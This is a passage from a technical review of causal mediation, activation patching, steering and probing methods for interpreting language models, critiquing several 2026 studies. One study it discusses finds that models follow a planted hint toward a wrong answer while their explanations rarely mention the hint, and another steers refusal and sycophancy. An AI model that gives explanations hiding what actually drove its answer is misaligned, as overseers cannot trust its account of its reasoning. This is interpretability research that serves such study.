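The direct and indirect effects can add up to far less than the total effect. Pearl's paper describes a patient who uses aspirin only when treated, and whom the drug helps only in combination with aspirin. If aspirin alone doesn't help either, the direct effect is 0 because the drug does nothing without aspirin, and the indirect effect is 0 because aspirin does nothing without the drug. Yet the treatment cures the patient. The same would happen in a network if a later neuron needed two signals at once. Patching the plural value of one signal into the singular sentence would change nothing, but patching its singular value into the plural sentence would remove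 the whole effect, so both patches are worth running.

The share of an effect that passes through a mediator can also exceed 100% or be negative. In Pearl's example, a contraceptive pill is suspected of causing blood clots, but it also prevents pregnancy, which itself can cause clots. The two effects have opposite signs, so the total may be small even if both are large.

### What is easier in a network than in people

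Natural effects are hard to measure in people because they combine two situations that can't both occur. Pearl credits Robins and Greenland (1992) with pointing out that one would have to test the same patients both with and without treatment. This is easy in a network. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) note in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* that researchers can obtain the output for the same input under any intervention they like.

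Mediation studies of networks also don't need an assumption that observational studies rely on. *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014) explains that natural effects are generally not identifiable if the treatment affects a third variable that influences both the mediator and the outcome. Transformers have many such variables. For example, an early-layer feature for the subject's number can affect both a later candidate and the output. Researchers can still measure natural effects when they can run the crossed combination and observe the output directly.

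Neuroscientists rarely have this option. Jones and Kording (2019), in *Quantifying the role of neurons for behavior is a mediation question*, describe an estimate that needs only recordings of a stimulus s, a neural response r and a behaviour b:

effect of r on b = Cov(s, b) / Cov(s, r)

The estimate is correct only if the stimulus affects the behaviour solely through the recorded coordinate. On balanced sentences from the constructed model, where the nearest noun is independent of the subject, it gives 3 for both h₁ and h₂, but the true values are 2 and 0. It attributes the entire effect of the subject's number to whichever coordinate the researcher recorded. Jones and Kording point out that researchers record only a tiny share of a brain's neurons, so such estimates can be arbitrarily wrong.

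Three problems remain even with full access to a network. The source and target inputs may differ in more than the property. The patched value may interact with the rest of the activation, as in the aspirin case. And when the candidate is a direction, what counts as "everything else" depends on which other directions are held fixed.

### An early study of gender bias

Vig and colleagues brought this method to language models with prompts such as "The nurse said that". GPT-2 small gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the ratio rose to 13.1, a change of about 4.5 in the logit difference. They then patched neurons at the position of the changed word to see which ones mediated the effect.

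Patching about 4% of the neurons together had as large an effect as patching all of them. Patching all of them always produces the total effect, because replacing every activation at the changed word is the same as replacing the word. A large enough candidate will therefore always pass a mediation test, so the result is informative only when the candidate is small.

Vig and colleagues also concluded that neurons amplify each other. In GPT-2 small, the effects of patching neurons one at a time summed to 4.0, while patching them together gave 112.3. Much of this gap may come from the measure, which is the proportional increase in the ratio of "he" to "she". When effects add in the logit difference, they multiply in this ratio. If 100 neurons each raised the ratio by 4%, their separate effects would sum to 4, but together they would raise it about fiftyfold without any interaction in the logits.

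To test attention heads, they took sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she" and changed "she" to "he". Patching ten of the 144 heads had the same effect as patching all of them. The separate effects of the heads summed to within about 11% of their joint effect, and the direct and indirect effects roughly added up to the total effect. This additivity was not guaranteed, because the model is not linear.

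Replacing "nurse" with "man" changes the gender and also removes the profession. The neurons' indirect effects therefore include the effect of any difference between the two words that influences the pronoun.

### Matched sources and targets

The choice of source input determines what a patch can show. The table gives the average change in L when the target is "The key to the cabinet".

| Source | What differs from the target | Patching h₁ | Patching h₃ |
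|---|---|---|---|
| "The keys to the cabinet" | Subject's number | +4 | 0 |
| "The key to the cabinets" | Nearest noun's number | 0 | +2 |
| "The keys to the cabinets" | Both | +4 | +2 |

Only the last source makes the confound h₃ look like a mediator of the subject's number. A researcher who draws plural sources at random from ordinary text will mostly get sentences like it, because the two nouns usually agree in number.

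The second source is a control that patches between inputs with the same value of the property. If a candidate carries only the subject's number, a patch between two singular subjects should have no effect on average. Because the noise differs between sentences, individual patches along h₁ still change L with a standard deviation of 1.4, so this control needs many pairs. Causal scrubbing, a method by Chan and colleagues that Geiger and colleagues describe, applies the same idea to a whole hypothesis about a network. It replaces each component's value with its value on a random input that, under the hypothesis, should leave that component's role unchanged. If the hypothesis is right, the model's behaviour should stay the same.

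A candidate might also carry the answer and not the property that leads to it. To separate these, one needs a source and a target that differ in the property but have the same answer. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, used such pairs for Wang and colleagues' name-completion task in GPT-2 small:

- "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to"
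- "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a book to"

The correct answer to both prompts is "Mary". According to the original analysis of this task, some attention heads signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and later heads use this signal to avoid that name. A patch that carries the position signal should therefore switch the model's answer to "John", while a patch that carries the answer itself would leave it as "Mary".

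Finally, an equal-sized patch elsewhere shows how much any replacement of that size would disturb the model. Patching h₁ changes the activation by a length of 2. A change of that length along a random direction typically moves L by only about 0.33. One can also use the stricter control directions for steering, or make the same replacement at another token or layer.

Some researchers patch with an average, a constant or added noise instead of a value from a matched input. Mueller and colleagues warn that these choices uncover different kinds of components. Patching with an average, for example, shows the effect of losing a signal but gives little information about where the signal came from.

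### A patch that creates its own path

Makelov and colleagues found that even a well-matched patch can mislead when the candidate is a direction. If v has length 1, patching along it gives the target the new activation

h_target + (v·h_source − v·h_target) v

In the constructed model, let v be (h₂ + h₄)/√2, the direction halfway between the unread coordinate h₂ and the dormant coordinate h₄. Its value is 0.71 on plural sentences and −0.71 on singular ones. Patching the plural value into a singular sentence therefore adds 1.41 along v, which raises both h₂ and h₄ by 1. The change in h₂ doesn't affect L, but h₄ goes from 0 to 1 and has a weight of 4, so L rises by 4.

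| Patched from the plural to the singular sentence | Change in L |
|---|---|
| h₁ | +4 |
| (h₂ + h₄)/√2 | +4 |
| h₂ alone | 0 |
| h₄ alone | 0 |
| (h₂ − h₄)/√2 | −4 |
| h₂ and h₄ together | 0 |
| All 768 coordinates | +4 |

By the formula for the indirect effect, v accounts for as much of the total effect as h₁ does. But the subject's number changes v only through h₂, and v changes the output only through h₄, so each half of the mediation claim is true of a different coordinate. No signal passes from h₂ to h₄ until the patch connects them.

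Searching for the direction with the strongest effect makes this worse. In the constructed model, the direction with the strongest effect changes L by about 8.5, more than the total effect of 6, and nearly half of its squared length lies on h₂ and h₄. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Emneby and colleagues used as the baseline for their probes, is such a search.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the problem in the layer 8 MLP of GPT-2 small. This MLP sits between the heads that write the position signal and the heads that read it, and Wang and colleagues had found that it contributes little to the task. Its 3,072 neurons write to only 768 coordinates, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in its hidden activations have no effect on anything later. The researchers used DAS to find one direction in those activations and another in the residual stream after the same layer, then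 tested both on new names, objects and sentence templates. The table shows how much of the preference for the right name each patch removed. A value above 100% means that, on average, the model came to prefer the other name.

| Patched | Preference removed | Answers that switched |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0% |
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of it that the MLP's output reads | 13.5% | 0.2% |
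| Only the unread part | 0% | 0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the part of it that the later heads read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the direction in the MLP removed almost half of the preference, while patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened it. The direction also lost most of its effect when its unread part, which can't influence the output by itself, was removed. The direction in the residual stream kept nearly all of its effect under the same test. Patching it still had a larger effect than patching the entire stream, so it may contain a little of the same artefact.

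They expect such directions in almost any MLP that lies between a component that writes a feature and one that reads it. The layer's output weights can nearly always produce the feature's direction from some pattern of hidden activity, and some other pattern that those weights ignore nearly always tracks the property. When they replaced the MLP's weights with random ones, they found a direction with an even stronger effect, which is good evidence that the effect did not come from that layer's training.

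The same mechanism may explain why ROME, which changes a fact by making a small edit to one MLP's output weights, also works in layers that don't seem to store the fact. In the middle layers of GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues could closely approximate ROME's edits with an intervention along one direction. When they removed the unread part of that direction, the intervention barely raised the probability of the new fact. A successful edit therefore doesn't show where the model stored the original fact.

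### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the term in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that natural inputs vary along many directions, and that there is no reason for all of this variation to avoid the directions the network does not read. In their view, a patch that uses this variation reveals a fact about the network's geometry.

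Wu and colleagues also argue that the test for the illusion rejects good directions. Makelov and colleagues had illustrated the illusion with a tiny network that turns an input x into the hidden values (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The third coordinate carries the signal, so patching it from an input of 5 into an input of 1 changes the output to 5. Wu and colleagues split this direction, (0, 0, 1), into an unread part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a read part, (0, 0.4, 0.2). By their calculation, patching along the read part raises the output only to 1.8, so the direction fails the test even though it is correct.

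This result depends on leaving the read part at its shortened length. The patching formula requires a direction of length 1. After rescaling to that length, the hidden values become (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5, so the direction passes. Wu and colleagues state in a footnote that rescaling would make the loss larger, but here it removes the loss. They are still right that the test doesn't work in this network. The network has a single output, so every direction that affects the output has the same read part after rescaling, and the misleading direction passes too. The MLP in GPT-2 writes to 768 coordinates, so different directions can have different read parts and the test can tell them apart.

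Another objection is that the change in logit difference can overstate a patch's effect. Wu and colleagues point out that a patch can halve the logit difference by lowering the probability of the right name only from 0.505 to 0.5025. The patch in the MLP switched only 4.2% of answers, which they regard as a failure to find any relevant structure. But GPT-2 started with an average logit difference of about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1 for the right name. Removing 46.7% of that leaves odds of between 6 and 7 to 1, which is a substantial change for one direction in one layer. Makelov and colleagues add that several components usually share a signal, so a real mediator may switch few answers when patched alone, as happened with h₁ on the "key" sentence.

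Wu and colleagues' criticism of a further experiment, on factual recall, is more convincing. Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts, such as one that makes GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction only has to make the model return the source's answer, and many directions could do that without representing anything general. The name experiment doesn't have this weakness, because it used new sentences for testing and also used pairs with the same answer.

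The two groups agree on most of the facts about GPT-2. Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment and also found that intervening on a direction in the residual stream after layer 8 switched about 70% of answers, while intervening on one in the MLP switched only 4%. They traced the signal mainly to that layer's attention heads and found that no single head was enough.

The remaining question is partly which units to use. If we treat (h₂ + h₄)/√2 and (h₂ − h₄)/√2 as the basic coordinates, both respond to the subject's number and both affect the output, but their effects cancel. The algebra allows this description, and Makelov and colleagues accept it for their tiny network. For real models, they argue that components such as heads and MLPs do different jobs and make sensible boundaries, and that it would be strange for every MLP between a component that writes information and one that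 reads it to contain strong signals that cancel exactly.

This answer seems sufficient for a claim that the model's own computation passes through a direction. When the subject's number changes naturally, what later layers receive from h₂ and h₄ does not depend on the coordinates used to describe it. The practical advice is therefore to search in the residual stream, through which everything a layer adds at a position must pass, and to compare each direction with its read part and with the whole component.

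### Truth and confidence

The percentages given earlier from *The Geometry of Truth* are shares of the gap between false and true statements, but they don't come from a mediation analysis. The experiment added the same vector to every false statement instead of patching in the value from a matched true one. The percentages therefore measure how strongly the model responds to a push along each direction, not how much of the difference between a true statement and its false counterpart normally passes through that direction.

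*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models use their confidence to decide when not to answer. The study gave models factual questions with four possible answers and a fifth option to abstain. In GPT-4o, confidence measured without the fifth option was a much better predictor of whether the model would later abstain than the difficulty of the question was. This is evidence that confidence and abstention are correlated, and the option to abstain could not have influenced the confidence measurement.

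For the causal test, they averaged Gemma 3 27B's activations on 25 questions where the model strongly preferred its best answer to abstaining, and subtracted the average for 25 questions where this preference was slight. They then steered the model along the resulting direction on 500 other questions. It abstained on 66.5% of them when steered furthest toward low confidence and 7.0% when steered furthest toward high confidence, compared with 28.2% without steering.

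They then asked how the steering worked, using two proposed mediators:

- **Confidence shift:** the change in the model's confidence in its best answer, minus the change in its confidence in abstaining.
- **Policy shift:** the change in how likely the model is to abstain at a given level of confidence, estimated from curves fitted with and without steering.

Regressions gave an indirect effect of −0.55 through confidence and −0.22 through policy, compared with a total effect of −0.82. Kumaran and colleagues report the indirect effects as 67.1% and 26.2% of the total and conclude that confidence is the main route. The remaining direct effect was −0.32, or 39% of the total, so the three shares add up to well over 100%. Kumaran and colleagues attribute this to the non-linear regression model.

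The larger problem is that they calculated the confidence shift from the probabilities that the model assigns to the five options, rather than from an internal quantity. The model picks the most probable option, so it abstains exactly when its confidence in abstaining exceeds its confidence in the best answer. The "mediator", added to its unsteered starting value, therefore already determines the choice, which made a strong link between the two inevitable. The policy shift has a similar flaw, because the curves are fitted to the choices that it is meant to explain.

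The steering effect is large and hard to dismiss, but what the direction represents is less certain. Kumaran and colleagues selected the questions by the margin between answering and abstaining, so the direction could represent a general readiness to answer. A stricter test of mediation would take the value along this direction from a question on which the model is confident, patch it into one on which it is not, and measure how much of the difference in abstention this reproduces. The two questions would need to match in other respects, such as topic and the position of the best answer.

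### Long answers

All of these experiments measure a choice between a few tokens. Many behaviours that researchers want to explain, such as writing in verse or flattering the user, show up only over a whole response. In *Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026) extend the method to these behaviours. They build a dataset of contrasting prompts, each with a long response that shows one behaviour or the other. They measure how strongly each component, such as an attention head, mediates the contrast, then steer the model through the strongest mediators.

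A natural counterpart to the logit difference here is the log-probability of one complete response minus that of the other:

log p(verse response | prompt) − log p(prose response | prompt)

Each term is a sum over tokens, with each token predicted from the prompt and the earlier part of the response. An indirect effect is then the change in this difference when a component takes its value from the contrasting prompt. The sum can hide where the effect occurs, because a patch that changes only the first few words, which often settle the form of the rest, can give the same sum as one that affects every line. Two long responses also differ in length, vocabulary and content, not only in the behaviour of interest, so they are much harder to match than "key" and "keys".

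Sankaranarayanan and colleagues tested their procedure on refusal, sycophancy and changes of style in three language models. When they steered only a few attention heads, heads chosen by mediation controlled the behaviour better than heads chosen with probes. This supports using mediation to find where to intervene, including when no single token expresses the property. The result is weaker evidence about what the chosen heads represent, since a head that carries something that regularly accompanies the behaviour, such as line breaks in verse, could also strongly mediate the contrast.

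## Studies that put one candidate through several tests

Checking whether the six tests agree requires running several of them on the same candidate. Kumaran and colleagues did this for confidence. Six other studies from 2026 did it for names, task answers, problem difficulty, arithmetic operations, misleading hints and the direction of cause and effect. In all six, probes or similar methods could read the property from the model, but later tests cast doubt on the claims, and which tests did so varied between studies.

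### Features that matter a little

*From Correlation to Cause* studies GPT-2 small on Wang and colleagues' name-completion task, where the right answer is the name that has appeared only once. It trained an SAE with 1,024 latents on layer 9 residual-stream activations at the final token of 2,000 prompts built from 16 names. Every name had a latent whose average activation was at least 30 when that name was the right answer and at most 7 when it was the repeated name. Each of the ten most selective latents perfectly separated prompts where its name was the answer from prompts without that name (AUROC 1.00).

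Ablating one latent lowered the logit difference by an average of 0.67, from a baseline of about 3.7, on prompts where the latent's name was the answer, and had almost no effect on other prompts. Ablating fifteen latents together lowered the average from 3.71 to 3.33, and the right name still had the higher logit on 98.4% of prompts. The study concludes that the latents contribute to the answer but that the model can also produce it in other ways.

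The first half of this conclusion has better support than the second. Each latent responds mainly to one name, so most of the fifteen were nearly inactive on any given prompt, and ablating them removed very little. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the model can still perform the task after losing fifteen copies of the same signal. Accuracy is also an insensitive measure here, because a lead of 3.7 can shrink considerably without changing the answer. The experiment compared results with those on other prompts rather than ablating other latents active on the same prompts, so removing any equally active latent might have had a similar effect.

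The study also reports that the most selective latents had the least effect. It measured selectivity as the ratio of a latent's average activation in the two roles, which ranged from 5 to 322, and found a correlation of −0.56 with the effect of ablation. Ten latents are too few to establish this, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.88 to 0.11. Without the three latents that have ratios of 80 or more, the correlation is +0.49. The effects were not very repeatable either. Ablating the latent for "Sid" lowered the logit difference by 0.34 in this analysis and by 0.85 in another measurement on ordinary prompts.

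The result was clearer when the wording changed to "After Mary and John arrived at the store, it was John who handed a drink to". The latents were nearly as active as before, but the average effect of ablating one fell from 0.89 to 0.42. The effect fell less for "Mary" (from 0.92 to 0.74) than for "Sid" (from 0.85 to 0.08). Patching the most important attention head had almost the same effect under both wordings. A latent can therefore keep tracking a property in a context where the model relies less on that latent.

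For eight names that the SAE had not seen in training, the most active latent was always one of three others, not one of the ten. One of those three responded to Anna, Mark, Tim and Kate alike. The pattern of one latent per name may therefore be largely due to the 16 names in the training prompts.

### Readable directions that do nothing when pushed

*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) examines when a readable property starts to affect a model's answers. It tests six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points in training and on four kinds of task. Some of the tasks add misleading cues or have a right answer that conflicts with a habit the model has learned. Logistic regression probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.99 on the development data in every model, even after 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps. The models' own answers improved much later. In the 12B model,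 the AUROC of the answer scores rose from 0.52 to 0.91 over training.

The first checkpoint came after 1,000 training steps, so these probes don't show that training made the property readable. Probes on a network with random weights might have done as well, as they did for sentiment in BERT.

Xun then added the probe direction, scaled to length 1, to the activations and measured the change in the correct token's lead over its strongest competitor. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, the effect was within two standard deviations of the average for random directions of the same length. Of the other five effects, four were negative and occurred in the first 2,000 steps. The fifth, which was positive, appeared in the 12B model at step 8,000 and had disappeared by step 16,000. Chance alone would produce about two exceptions among 48 results.

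Xun's explanation is that the model writes the property more and more strongly along the probe direction while its output depends less and less on that direction. The typical size of the activations along the direction grew up to 57-fold during training. By the end of training, the effect of a push of length 1, divided by that size, was only about 0.1% in the three largest models.

This ratio can't support the explanation. If the values along a direction double and each unit still has the same effect, the direction contributes twice as much to the output, yet the ratio halves. The relevant quantity is the size of the values multiplied by the effect per unit. In the final 12B model, this product is only about 0.005 logits, so the direction seems to matter very little, but that doesn't show that the model stopped using it over time.

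The fixed push length also makes checkpoints hard to compare. In the 12B model, a push of length 1 was 26 times the typical value along the direction at the first checkpoint and less than half of it at the last. Xun reports that the other strengths tested had no effect either. But the measurements are noisy. The largest effect of a unit push anywhere was 0.016 logits, while a random direction typically had an effect of about 0.03 in the two largest models. Because of this noise, the experiment could have missed small effects in those models, and the one positive result is doubtful. A replication on two OLMo-2 models had similar results, but the effects were weaker.

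Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, avoided the problem of a fixed length by scaling their pushes to natural variation. They studied problem difficulty in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model trained to reason at length before answering, using 500 programming problems and 500 mathematics problems. They estimated each problem's difficulty from how often 32 models solved it. On the programming problems, linear probes explained 22–37% of the variation in difficulty across six reasoning models, while simple prompt features such as length explained about 4%.

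The outcome in this study was how directly the activation moves during the reasoning, not the model's answer. Directness is the straight-line distance from start to end divided by the length of the path. After adjustment for text length, harder programming problems had more direct paths, with a rank correlation of 0.45–0.48 depending on the layer. Gjølbye and colleagues used four methods to test whether the difficulty direction accounts for this correlation.

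Two of them involved removing directions. Projecting out the probe direction changed the correlation by less than 0.03% at every layer tested. Removing further directions, until a probe could explain almost none of the difficulty, changed it only from 0.4829 to 0.4828. These results are not decisive because the researchers edited recorded activations after the model had finished, which left its computation unchanged. One direction also contributes very little to a distance measured over thousands of coordinates, and removing random directions made just as little difference.

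The mediation analysis also relied on recordings. It compared the variation in path shape explained by the probe's predictions with the variation explained by the actual difficulty. For programming the ratio was 0.17, with a 95% interval from 0.001 to 3.16, and for mathematics the interval extended to 371. These intervals are compatible with both almost no mediation and complete mediation, so the result is inconclusive.

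Steering provides the main causal evidence. The researchers pushed the activations throughout the reasoning by up to three standard deviations either way, along the probe direction, a random direction or a perpendicular one. Reasoning length stayed between about 38,000 and 41,000 tokens in all conditions, and the correlation between difficulty and path shape didn't change consistently with the strength of the push. But this correlation is noisy. At strength zero all three conditions are the same unmodified model, yet they gave correlations of 0.53, 0.37 and 0.32, so only a large effect on the correlation would have stood out.

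Gjølbye and colleagues conclude that the four tests are "jointly inconsistent with a causal role" for the direction. The steering result supports this conclusion for reasoning length, where the noise was small. The tests provide much less evidence about path shape, and none about whether the direction affects the answer.

A second study, *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026), supports the result for length. In its preregistered test, pushing activations at layer 15 of a Qwen model two standard deviations along a difficulty direction did not change reasoning length. The push did change the probe's readings in later layers, so the null result cannot be explained by the model removing the push before those layers could respond.

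A model can depend on an activation even when the probe directions in it have no special effect. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) studied a network that solves Sudoku, mazes and other puzzles by repeatedly updating two internal states. Probes could read many task variables from both states, but ablating the probes' directions did about as much damage as ablating the same number of random ones. Intervening on a whole state had a much larger effect, so the network depends on something in those states that the probes did not isolate.

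### Controls that work about as well as the candidate

*Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* used five kinds of prompt, including arithmetic, dates and clock times, to look for attention heads that a task depends on in Qwen, Llama and Mistral models with 7–8 billion parameters. It then tested whether a candidate head's activation carries the requested computation from one prompt to another. The full transfer test was run in about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and prompt type, and no head passed.

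A study of clock arithmetic in Qwen shows why the control matters. Ablating five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 on clock prompts and by at most 0.486 on other kinds of prompt. Restoring the leading head's normal activations on the prompt tokens reversed 82% of the drop. Patching this head's activations from a prompt that adds times into one that subtracts them raised the log-probability of the source prompt's answer by 1.209.

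In the control, where the source prompt asked for the same operation as the target, it rose by 1.338, so the patch seems to carry general content from the source prompt rather than the instruction to add. This is plausible because the head is in the first layer and has access to little besides the tokens themselves. Probes could identify the type of task from the selected heads with 76–93% accuracy, but some of the main directions within the heads followed the surface form of the prompt.

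The study also checked whether its method could detect a state that does transfer. When a prompt left the task open, adding a known task direction to Qwen's activations raised the success rate from 27% to 80%. When the prompt explicitly asked for a different task, adding the same direction had no effect. The head tests all use prompts with an explicit request, so they lack a positive control for that kind of prompt.

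In a related experiment on problems such as (a + b) × c, a direction that clearly separated plus from minus was added to Qwen's activations. This never produced the other operation's answer in 32 attempts to change plus to minus and 32 to change minus to plus. The upper confidence limit on the success rate is 10.9% in each case, so a large effect is unlikely, although in one of the two cases the intervention barely affected the output.

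*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) examined whether a model's explanation of its answer draws on what caused that answer. The study added a one-sentence hint to multiple-choice questions, saying that a domain expert had chosen a particular wrong option. With the hint, three models (Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-3B) chose that option 64–68 percentage points more often, but their explanations mentioned the expert in only 0.4–6.4% of cases.

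One experiment patched components from the run that produced the answer into the run that explained it. This moved the measured output by 0.194 when both runs contained the same hint, and by 0.189 when the source run contained a hint for a different option. As with the attention heads, nearly all of the effect came from patching in another run's activations, regardless of what those activations represented.

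The main experiment used directions for the option that the expert named. Eftekharizadeh fitted them to the differences between activations on pairs of prompts with different hints. On held-out questions, they explained 94–97% of the variation in those differences. Eftekharizadeh then projected out the relevant direction at the last token of the question and measured how far this moved the model's predictions at the start of the explanation, as a share of the change that a different hint would cause.

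The largest effect was in Llama-3.2-3B, at 0.28% of the change from a different hint. It was reliably larger than the effect of random directions matched to the activations' covariance. Eftekharizadeh then used a stricter control, which scrambles the identity of the option:

1. Randomly relabel the answer options, separately for each training question.
2. Fit new directions to the same activations with the same procedure.
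3. Apply the same intervention along the new directions.

Edits along the scrambled directions were about the same size as the real edits and reproduced 61–76% of the effect. The rule fixed in advance required the upper confidence limit for this share to be below 50%. The covariance-matched control alone would not have revealed the problem.

This control has the same weakness as Luo and colleagues' shuffled signs. The scrambled fit still uses real differences between hints, mixed at random. With at most seven options, those differences span no more than six dimensions, so a random mixture can overlap substantially with the real direction. Removing the scrambled direction may therefore remove some real information about the hint. The result shows that the effect is not specific to the direction for one pair of options, but it is weaker evidence that the effect is unrelated to the hint. The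 cosines between the real and scrambled directions would help settle this.

In Qwen3-1.7B the intervention had no detectable effect, and in Qwen3-8B the effect was negligible. A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed on one endpoint. Eftekharizadeh replaced the value along the direction with its value under a different hint, which produced 0.05% of the natural change and met the criterion against both controls. But the edits along the real direction were about three times as large as the edits along the scrambled directions and twelve times as large as the edits along the random directions.

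A direction that tracks the hint will change more when the hint changes, so some imbalance is unavoidable in this test. Scaling the control edits to the same length would give a fairer comparison. Naming a different option in the hint also meant that the expert no longer agreed with the answer being explained. The pass is therefore weak evidence that the explanation uses the option's identity.

Results from the same model show why the rules had to be fixed in advance. On the data used to finalise the design, projecting the direction out had an effect of 0.0018, with an interval that excluded zero, but on the test data the effect was −0.0006 and the interval included zero.

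### Reading an answer that the model does not give

*Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) tested Qwen2.5 models from 0.5B to 72B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B on 80 yes/no questions about stories that contradict common sense, such as one in which smoking prevents lung cancer. In every model, a probe trained on ordinary questions recovered the answer that the story supports with at least 96.9% accuracy. The models themselves gave that answer only 35–52.5% of the time.

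The probes scored 30–36 percentage points higher than they did on a control task with random labels, so memorisation doesn't explain their scores. The results of tests for confounds were less clear. Ding and Zhang built six kinds of story, including some in which two events only share a cause. The probe was right on all six kinds when it had trained on examples of each. When Ding and Zhang left two kinds out of training, it was right on only 8.3% of the examples of one of them.

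The readout was also less stable than the high scores suggest. When a new probe was trained for each of five wordings of the questions, every probe was right at least 95% of the time on its own wording. But a probe trained on one wording averaged 67.2% on the others and was sometimes at chance, and no single direction tested worked for all five.

To test whether Qwen2.5-7B uses the information, Ding and Zhang took pairs of prompts with cause and effect swapped and found the main direction along which the paired activations differ. Projecting out this direction at layer 27 reduced the difference between the model's next-token predictions for the two prompts by 96%, while projecting out a random direction changed it by less than 1%. However, layer 27 is the last layer, so only the final normalisation and the output matrix follow it. Removing the main difference between two activations at that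 point will usually make the predictions similar, so we learn little from the result about how the model reaches its answer.

Changing the value along this direction did not switch the answers. Even setting it two standard deviations above the average for ordinary questions left accuracy almost the same. But accuracy was a poor measure for this test. The right answer was "yes" for 47.5% of the questions, so pushing all the answers the same way would correct some and spoil others. The share of "yes" answers is a better measure, and it rose only from 67.5% to 71.3%, or by three questions out of 80.

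Ding and Zhang also took questions that the model had got wrong and replaced the whole final-layer activation with one from an ordinary question that it had got right. This corrected 24 of 42 answers, compared with 13 when the activation came from a random question. The activation after the last layer determines the next token, so the patch copies the other question's answer, and the 24 successes are the cases where that answer happened to be right for both questions. Ding and Zhang instead take the result as evidence that the full activation can cause the right answer.

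Changing the form of the question was more revealing. Qwen2.5-7B was right on 26.3% of the items when asked whether one thing causes another, but on 98.8% when it had to choose between the two causal directions, labelled A and B. The right option was apparently always A, but a general preference for A is unlikely to explain the result, because the model chose A less than 40% of the time in another format where A stood for "yes". The model seems able to use the information from the story but often doesn't when it answers yes or no.

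### What a failed test rules out

A null result for one direction doesn't rule out that the model uses the property. In the constructed example, pushing along the OLS probe has no effect, even though the subject's number affects the verb by other routes.

A null result is easier to interpret after checking whether the property affects the output at all. By the end of training, the 12B Pythia model's answers tracked the target property well (AUROC 0.91), so the model must have been using it somewhere. Xun's null result at that checkpoint therefore reflects the chosen direction, location or strength. At step 1,000, the same model's answers were close to chance, so a null result could also mean that the model did not use the property yet.

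When changing the candidate direction doesn't affect the output, replacing the whole activation can help explain why. If the replacement does change the output, as in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, the search probably picked the wrong direction or too few directions. If it doesn't, a better probe at that location is unlikely to help. This check is only informative at a layer followed by more computation, since replacing the final activation always changes the output.

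The push may also have been too weak or too strong. Swapping in a value from another input avoids choosing a strength, but the swap may be small if the two inputs barely differ along the direction.

Eftekharizadeh recommends that when a control fails, the verdict for the tested pathway should be only "not established". This is a sensible default, but some negative results justify a stronger conclusion. In that study the effect of changing the hint is known, and in Llama-3.2-3B the intervention reproduced at most 0.35% of it (the upper end of the confidence interval). Even if all of that 0.35% were specific to the hint, the tested direction at that position would be a negligible route for the hint's effect. The explanation prompt still contains the sentence about the expert, so the hint can reach later tokens directly from there.

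### Candidates that passed

*Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* includes a small successful case as a check on its method. It trained a two-layer transformer to add and subtract modulo 10 with three different random seeds, and all three models learned the task perfectly. In one of them, patching the residual stream at the token that states the operation transferred the operation in 97% of cases. Adding the average difference between the two operations' activations raised the rate of answers for the other operation from 4% to 94%, compared with 33% for the strongest control of the same size.

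This direction passed the causal test, and the activation it came from passed the interchange test. The other two models solved the task equally well but had no comparably strong and compact signal at that token. So even with the same architecture and training task, one model may have a simple direction for a property while another spreads the information out or stores it elsewhere.

Makelov and colleagues found a direction in GPT-2's residual stream that has one of the better records on these tests among candidates from pretrained models, although part of its effect may be an artefact of the search used to find it.

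### Results by test

In the table below, "mixed" means that a candidate passed some versions of a test and failed others. None of the studies tested its candidate for connectivity, although the weights of all the models were available.

| Study | Candidate | Decodability | Selectivity | Stability | Connectivity | Causal effect | Mediation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *From Correlation to Cause* | Latents for names | Passed | Passed for the training names | Mixed | Not run | Passed, without a matched control | Not run |
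| Xun | Probe directions in Pythia | Passed | Not run | Not run | Not run | Failed in 43 of 48 cells | Not run |
| Gjølbye and colleagues | Difficulty direction | Passed | Partly run | Not run | Not run | Failed for reasoning length | Inconclusive |
| *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* | Attention heads | Passed | Mixed | Not run | Not run | Passed | Failed |
| *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* | Operation direction in one small model | Not run | Not run | Not run | Not run | Passed | Passed |
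| Eftekharizadeh | Directions for the hinted option | Passed | Not run | Not run | Not run | Failed | Failed in three models, passed in one with unequal edits |
| Ding and Zhang | Direction for the supported answer | Passed | Mixed | Mixed | Not run | Mixed | Inconclusive |

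## Whether the six tests form an order

The six tests would form an order if passing one guaranteed passing every earlier one. Researchers sometimes assume some of these guarantees. For example, *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (2026) treats decodability as necessary, but not sufficient, for a causal role. Only a few such guarantees hold in the constructed model.

### Five candidates and their results

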